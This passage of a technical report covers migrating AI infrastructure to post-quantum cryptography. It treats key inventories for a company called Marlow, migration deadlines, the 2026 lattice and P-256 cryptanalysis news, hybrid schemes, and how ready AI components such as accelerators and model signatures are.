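NIST's project is at an earlier stage. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to ask whether it should build a working demonstration. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses the US administration's new term "Super Intelligence" for AI, offers a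 summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

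## Replacing weak algorithms across AI infrastructure

Marlow's workload certificates, sign-in tokens and model signatures depend on a few public-key algorithms, mostly elliptic-curve ones. If someone finds a faster attack on one of these algorithms, every key of that type becomes weaker at once, even one generated last week that has never left its HSM. Rotating keys does not help, because a new key of the same type has the same weakness.

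### How a sound key becomes unsafe

A key's strength is the number of steps the best known attack on it takes. For the elliptic curve P-256, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible private keys. Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist, so this figure could fall, but it cannot rise.

According to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, early versions of TLS used 512-bit RSA keys, and the accepted minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and 2,048 bits in 2014 as computers and attacks improved. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports that an Anthropic researcher recently used Claude and spare GPUs to break an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits in ten days.

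Longer keys protect well against gradual improvements in attacks but not against a large quantum computer. Such a machine could run Shor's algorithm, which recovers RSA and elliptic-curve private keys in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with key length. Doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight, whereas on an ordinary computer it can square the work. Symmetric encryption is much less exposed. The best known general quantum attack on AES-256 still needs around 2^128 steps, so Marlow can keep the master keys in its KMS.

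The keys that AI infrastructure has to replace are those used for public-key cryptography. NIST published three post-quantum standards in 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA also makes signatures but relies only on hash functions.

### From one question to a work plan

In early December 2026, Google gave every website operator a reason to ask where they use P-256. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA on that curve. Visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning. Marlow has about 100 days, and its inventory can turn the question into a list in five steps:

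1. Collect the names. The same curve appears in software as P-256, secp256r1 and prime256v1, so a search for one name misses entries under the other two.
2. Follow the links backwards. In Marlow's sample CBOM, the algorithm entry `alg/ecdsa-p256-sha256` leads to the model signing key, and the key leads to the release application.
3. Separate the uses. Chrome's deadline applies to the authority's key and not to the site's own key. A certificate can hold an RSA key for Marlow's server and still carry a P-256 signature from the authority.
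4. Ask the suppliers. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports P-256 keys in the certificate chains of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic's API. Marlow's gateway calls such services but is not a browser, so Chrome's change will not interrupt those calls.
5. Add what decides the order: what each key protects, for how long, who can change it, and whether the software already supports a replacement.

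The number of certificates that count as using P-256 depends heavily on whether an inventory checks the key that signed the certificate or the public key inside it. Infobae cites an analysis by the site ctlogs.dev of the 629.3 million certificates issued in November, which found that authorities with P-256 keys had signed 173.2 million of them, or 27.5%. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports, using figures from the same site, that a little more than half of the new certificates contained a P-256 public key. An inventory that records only "uses P-256" would lead many teams to replace certificates that Chrome will continue to accept.

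Marlow's plan could look like this:

| Order | System | Change | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key agreement on the live service | Turn on X25519MLKEM768, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM | Usually a server setting; until then, anyone can record traffic to decrypt later |
| 2 | The live service's certificate | Get one from an authority that signs with RSA or P-384 | Fixed date, 15 March 2027 |
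| 3 | Delivery of the model key to attested servers | Encrypt the key with ML-KEM as well as the present method | Needs new code in the virtual machine and the KMS |
| 4 | Sign-in token signing key | P-384 or longer RSA now, ML-DSA later | A forger could enter any account, but every service that checks tokens must support the new algorithm first |
| 5 | Model signing key | Add an ML-DSA signature beside the old one | Only Marlow's own servers check it |
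| 6 | Workload certificates | Change the private authority's key, then the certificates | They last an hour, so the second step is nearly automatic |
| 7 | Processors' attestation keys | Ask the chip makers for dates | Marlow cannot change them |

Row 7 is last because Marlow can do little about it, not because it matters least. By contrast, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), from the US Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies to find systems that cannot support the new algorithms and prioritize them for replacement or shutdown. For Marlow, this means putting the requirement into its next server contract now.

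Planning can also start with the data. ExecutiveGov reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a G7 working group advise organisations to identify critical data first, then inventory their cryptography, map its dependencies and write a plan. This order suits a large organisation better. Shaw's scan of five libraries produced 5,775 matches, which are hard to prioritise without knowing what the code protects.

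### When migration is too late

An attacker does not need a quantum computer today to profit from one later. Anyone who can record encrypted traffic can store it and decrypt it once the machine exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The usual planning rule compares three lengths of time:

migration is late if x + y > Q

Here x is the time needed to migrate, y is how long the data must stay secret and Q is the time until an attack is possible. Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, rearranges the rule to give the latest year to start migrating, 2026 + Q − x − y. In his example, Q = 14, x = 4 and y = 10, so the latest start is 2026. For digital signatures he sets y to about zero, because forging a signature in 2040 does not help an attacker who wanted access in 2030.

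Nobody knows Q, so the table uses two guesses, an attack in 2035 (Q = 9) and one in 2030 (Q = 4). The other numbers are assumptions about Marlow.

| What an attack would expose | x | y | Latest start, attack in 2035 | Latest start, attack in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations between policyholders and the assistant | 2 years | 10 years | 2023 | 2018 |
| Model weights | 2 years | 3 years | 2030 | 2025 |
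| Firmware keys fixed in accelerators | 9 years | 0 | 2026 | 2021 |
| The live service's certificate | 1 year | 0 | 2034 | 2029 |

Protection for the conversations is already late under either guess. The conversations contain medical and financial details that stay sensitive for a decade, so an attacker who decrypts them in 2035 could still profit from anything recorded since 2025. AES-256 protects the stored copies, but the connections that carried them are at risk because the two sides used an elliptic curve to agree on a key.

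The deadline for model weights is later because a newer model will probably make them much less valuable within three years. They still depend on public-key cryptography when Marlow's KMS sends the model's data key to an attested server, because the KMS encrypts that key with a public key the server has just made. A thief who recorded this exchange and copied the encrypted model file could later recover the data key and decrypt the weights. If Marlow's weights would stay valuable for eight years instead of three, the latest start under the first guess would move from 2030 to 2025.

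Firmware keys are slow to replace, though they have no secrecy period. An accelerator checks its firmware against a public key, or a hash of one, that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip, and the code that performs the first check is usually permanent too. The table allows three years to design and build a chip that accepts new signatures and another six until Marlow retires the last old chip. If attackers could forge the manufacturer's signature before then, they could install firmware that copies the weights, and no software update would restore the first check.

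Replacing weak encryption usually comes before replacing weak signatures, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, while a signature only has to resist forgery as long as somebody relies on it. According to Cloudflare, harvested traffic is the main threat while a quantum attack is far off, but forged identities become the main threat once it is near. Keys fixed in hardware are an exception to the usual order even if the attack is far off.

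### Deadlines

US Executive Order 14412 follows the same sequence. It requires agencies to use post-quantum key establishment in all high-value and high-impact systems by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. This part of the order does not cover national security systems. Besides its work on the CBOM, NIST must complete a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027.

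OMB issued its memorandum on 24 June 2026, two days after the order. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans. OMB also applies the two deadlines to other systems with highly sensitive data or particular exposure, and sets a 2035 deadline for everything else, subject to risk and to what vendors offer. It repeats an earlier requirement to support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, because post-quantum key agreement on the web is based on that version.

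AI companies that sell to the government may face a separate rule. The executive order gives procurement officials until 19 December 2026 to propose requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The scope of the proposal could change.

| Source | First date | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and OMB | October 2026: agencies' plans | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
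| European Union roadmap, June 2025 | End of 2026: national plans and first pilots | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | End of 2035, as far as feasible |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | 2028: full discovery and a plan | 2031 | 2035 |

The European and British dates are guidance, with no general penalty for missing them. The European roadmap also sets a target of making quantum-safe signatures the default for software and firmware updates by the end of 2030. Australia's guidance is for organisations to have a refined plan by the end of 2026, according to the Australian Computer Society.

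Some companies are moving faster than any of these governments. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) gives 2029 as Google's target for its whole transition, and Cloudflare has the same target. After the discoveries of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that they would move the migration of their own systems up to the first half of 2027 and finish critical systems sooner.

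### The discoveries of 2026

Several results in 2026 changed how much cryptographers trust particular algorithms, and press reports often confused them.

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found an attack that exploits a symmetry in the algebra HAWK's designers chose. Keyfactor, a vendor of certificate software, writes that the attack effectively halved the secret key and that HAWK's team withdrew the scheme, while ACS says NIST removed it. If an attack on a key had taken 2^128 steps, halving the exponent would leave 2^64, which is within reach of a large organisation. No finished standard uses HAWK's design, so nobody had to replace a key. Related work on AES reached only seven rounds of the ten-round version and does not affect the full cipher.

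On 31 July, Daniel Simon, an early contributor to quantum computing, posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely linked to lattices. If it had worked, it would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) solves a variant of that problem. Its author found the main result in a conversation with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. Lattice encryption relies on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from equations that contain small random errors. The paper explains that the result does not break learning with errors because the algorithm needs a very large number of specially prepared quantum states, and the known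 methods for converting the lattice problem produce too few of them.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four lattice papers with results from unreleased Claude models. The most important, whose title begins "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices and module lattices", presents an algorithm that exploits the repeated algebraic structure of module lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use this structure to keep their keys short. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the method is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

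"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the work grows with the size n of the problem, and an invented example shows why this can be irrelevant at real sizes. Suppose that

old method = 2^(n/4) steps

new method = 2^(20 × (log2 n)²) steps

With made-up constants, the old method takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^2000 at n = 1,024, the dimension of the strongest version of ML-KEM. The new method is faster only above n ≈ 15,500. The actual attack is likewise faster only at dimensions much larger than ML-KEM uses. Three outside reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that it would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

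The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 independent cryptographers who saw the papers in advance, reached the same conclusion. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports their finding that, at the sizes in NIST's standards, the new method needs far more computing resources than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The group also reported that Anthropic had found no improved attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. However, Anthropic said the work lowered its confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

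On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and urged operators of national security systems to accelerate their migration immediately. Many readers connected the warning to Anthropic's papers, but a US official said it concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

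The 5 December statement confirmed that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no software patch can remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The two companies are withholding their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

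Nobody has said publicly which algorithm is affected. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had no inside information but understood that there had been a substantial advance in attacks that use ordinary computers against at least one widely deployed public-key system. Its engineers assume that a well-resourced state could now carry out such an attack, and they describe this as an immediate but narrow threat to high-value targets. CNA reports that several cryptographers, including Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda, pointed to P-256.

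The browser makers' behaviour fits that guess. Google is dropping authorities with P-256 keys but will accept other conventional algorithms, and Mozilla will prefer the longer curve P-384 where post-quantum key agreement isn't available. Moving to a longer curve makes sense if the attack gets much harder as the curve grows, but would make little sense if elliptic curves had failed altogether. This is an inference from precautions, and the consultant Nadim Kobeissi told CNA that nothing in them indicates a practical break of P-256 today.

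The discovery could make Q very small for one algorithm while leaving it at several years for the rest. If a few governments can already compute a P-256 private key from its public key, the keys worth attacking first are signing keys with many dependants, such as a certificate authority's. Chrome's first deadline is accordingly for signatures, which the executive order puts later. The discovery also means that a query for P-256 alone is too narrow. Marlow's engineers log in with Ed25519 keys, which use a different curve of similar length, and Mozilla lists P-256, Curve25519 and 2,048-bit RSA as the weaker algorithms it wants to move away from.

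### New standards now, both together, or agility first

Cryptographers and officials broadly agree that organisations should start replacing weak algorithms. They disagree about whether to keep the old algorithms alongside the new ones, and about how much effort to put into making future replacements possible.

The argument for moving straight to the new standards is that the old ones are riskier. The review group wrote that delay would prolong reliance on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. Moving directly also requires only one migration. OMB lets agencies combine old and new algorithms but calls this an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", because they would have to test two algorithms now and remove one later.

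The case for combining them, in what engineers call a hybrid, is that an attacker has to break both. In a hybrid TLS connection, the two sides agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then derive the session key from the pair:

session key = KDF(elliptic-curve secret ‖ ML-KEM secret)

Here KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs so that nobody can compute the output without knowing all of them. In X25519MLKEM768, the client's ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes and the elliptic-curve key adds only 32, less than 3% more. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects to "throwing away a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation", partly because a new implementation of ML-KEM may contain mistakes unrelated to lattices. He also thinks that discussion of the module structure covers only part of what an attacker could target.

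According to an early 2025 summary in *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, Germany's information security office recommends hybrids for lattice algorithms, while Britain aims to use the new algorithms alone but accepts hybrids where they speed up migration. The events of November and December strengthened the case for hybrids, at least for encryption. The lattice papers slightly weakened confidence in the lattice half of a hybrid, and the undisclosed discovery may have weakened the other half. A hybrid stays secure if either problem turns out to be serious, but not if both do.

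The third position puts cryptographic agility first, meaning the ability to change algorithms, keys and protocols without rebuilding or stopping a system. Thoughtworks cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that the defence is the same whether the threat comes from quantum computers, AI or clever people. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, similarly argues that cryptographers have always planned for their algorithms to become obsolete. The HAWK design failed after years of review, though before anyone depended on it.

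According to OMB, agility requires libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, programs that read the choice of algorithm from a settings file, protocols that let the two sides negotiate the algorithm, and a KMS and HSMs that support the new key types. A change of algorithm can still fail when no algorithm names are hardcoded. Suppose Marlow's release job reads its signature algorithm from a file, but its database reserves 64 bytes for each signature. Switching to ML-DSA would fail because its signatures take at least 2,420 bytes. OMB's guide gives their size as about 1–2 KB, so a database field based on that figure would also be too small.

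Negotiation can also expose clients to downgrade attacks. If a server still accepts an old algorithm to support old clients, an attacker may be able to steer a new client towards it. Agility therefore includes the ability to switch algorithms off. Many of the most vocal advocates of agility, including Keyfactor, sell tools for it.

Agility alone protects no data, so an organisation that spends three years making its systems flexible will lose three more years of recorded traffic. For connections, it makes sense to turn on hybrid key agreement now, since common software already includes it. For signatures, agility deserves more of the effort because the standards for web certificates are unfinished. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the review group recommending all three approaches together. The group also asked NIST to standardise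 more designs based on different mathematics.

The group's advice to choose the highest security level each application can support is harder to follow. The common hybrid uses the middle version of ML-KEM. Switching to the strongest version would add 864 bytes to each connection. Most services could handle that, but browsers and servers have to offer the stronger version first.

Marlow can measure its agility with a drill in which it changes one certificate's algorithm in a test system and records how long each step takes and which programs fail. The result would also replace the guess for x in the planning rule with a measurement.

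### How ready AI components are

| Component | Key agreement | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Inference connections | Available in browsers and many servers | No public post-quantum certificates yet |
| Cluster networks | Available in remote-login and container tools; much GPU traffic has no encryption | Possible inside a private certificate system |
| Model files | Not involved in signing | Current tools mostly use elliptic curves |
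| Accelerators and processors | Depends on the vendor's firmware | Keys and first checks fixed in hardware |

**Inference connections** are furthest along. Mozilla reports that 52% of the TLS handshakes Firefox starts already use post-quantum key agreement, and that the main limit is servers that do not offer it. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* puts the share at more than 65% for human traffic to Cloudflare. Both figures describe people using browsers. They would not include an insurer's program that calls Marlow's API, which may use an old library that never offers ML-KEM.

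Signatures lag because of their size. Opening a secure web page typically involves five signatures and two public keys. With P-256 these take about 450 bytes. With the smallest version of ML-DSA they take

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

Browser makers therefore plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority signs one value that covers a large batch of certificates, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. With a million certificates in a batch, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Google expects authorities to offer these certificates very early in 2027. IETF's *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, a guide from June 2026, warns that the post-quantum transition may require significant protocol redesign, unlike earlier changes of algorithm, and web certificates are a clear case. Cloudflare plans to adopt ML-DSA first for its connections to customers'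 servers, then for visitors' connections in mid-2027.

**Cluster networks** are partly ready for post-quantum cryptography. Bin Junaid's scan found ML-KEM in the `ssh` program and in docker and containerd, but this does not show that any two machines use it. Traffic between GPUs is often unencrypted. Where operators encrypt it with pre-installed AES keys, quantum computers pose little additional threat. Workload certificates are easier to move to post-quantum algorithms than public ones, because Marlow runs the certificate authority and both ends of each connection. In November, Mozilla added support for post-quantum authentication to Firefox, which organisations with such private systems can use.

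**Model signatures** are technically the easiest to change. A signature of a few kilobytes is negligible beside a 2-terabyte model, and only Marlow's own servers verify it. The obstacle is the tooling, because the OpenSSF tool's ordinary signing keys are elliptic-curve keys and Sigstore's one-time keys normally use P-256. Marlow could add a separate ML-DSA signature to the same manifest and require its servers to check both, since a server that accepted either one would be only as secure as the weaker signature. Signatures on published models are harder to fix, because people outside Marlow have old verification software and a forged signature could make an altered copy look like the original.

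**Accelerators and processors** are the least ready, and there is little public information about them. OMB says device attestation must move to post-quantum algorithms to prevent spoofing, but gives no date specific to chips. Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security core started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, added ML-DSA in its second version, but that is little evidence of what the accelerators already in data centres support. Phones may be ready sooner, since Google is adding quantum-resistant signatures to Android 17's start-up process.

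Suspicion about P-256 makes this a concern now as well as in the 2030s. NVIDIA's and AMD's attestation keys use P-384, but Intel's attestation certificates, including the root, use P-256. The attackers in TEE.fail needed a server and an interposer to steal one processor's key. Someone who could compute a P-256 private key from the public key would need neither, and could use Intel's root key to certify any processor. They could also get past Sakurai's list of approved machines by copying an approved identifier into the false certificate.

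Marlow can't fix this itself, but it can ask its cloud provider which algorithms its servers' reports use, record the answer in the inventory, and avoid relying on a processor's report alone to release a model key. If Marlow also required key requests to come from the provider's own network, a forger would have to get inside that network first.
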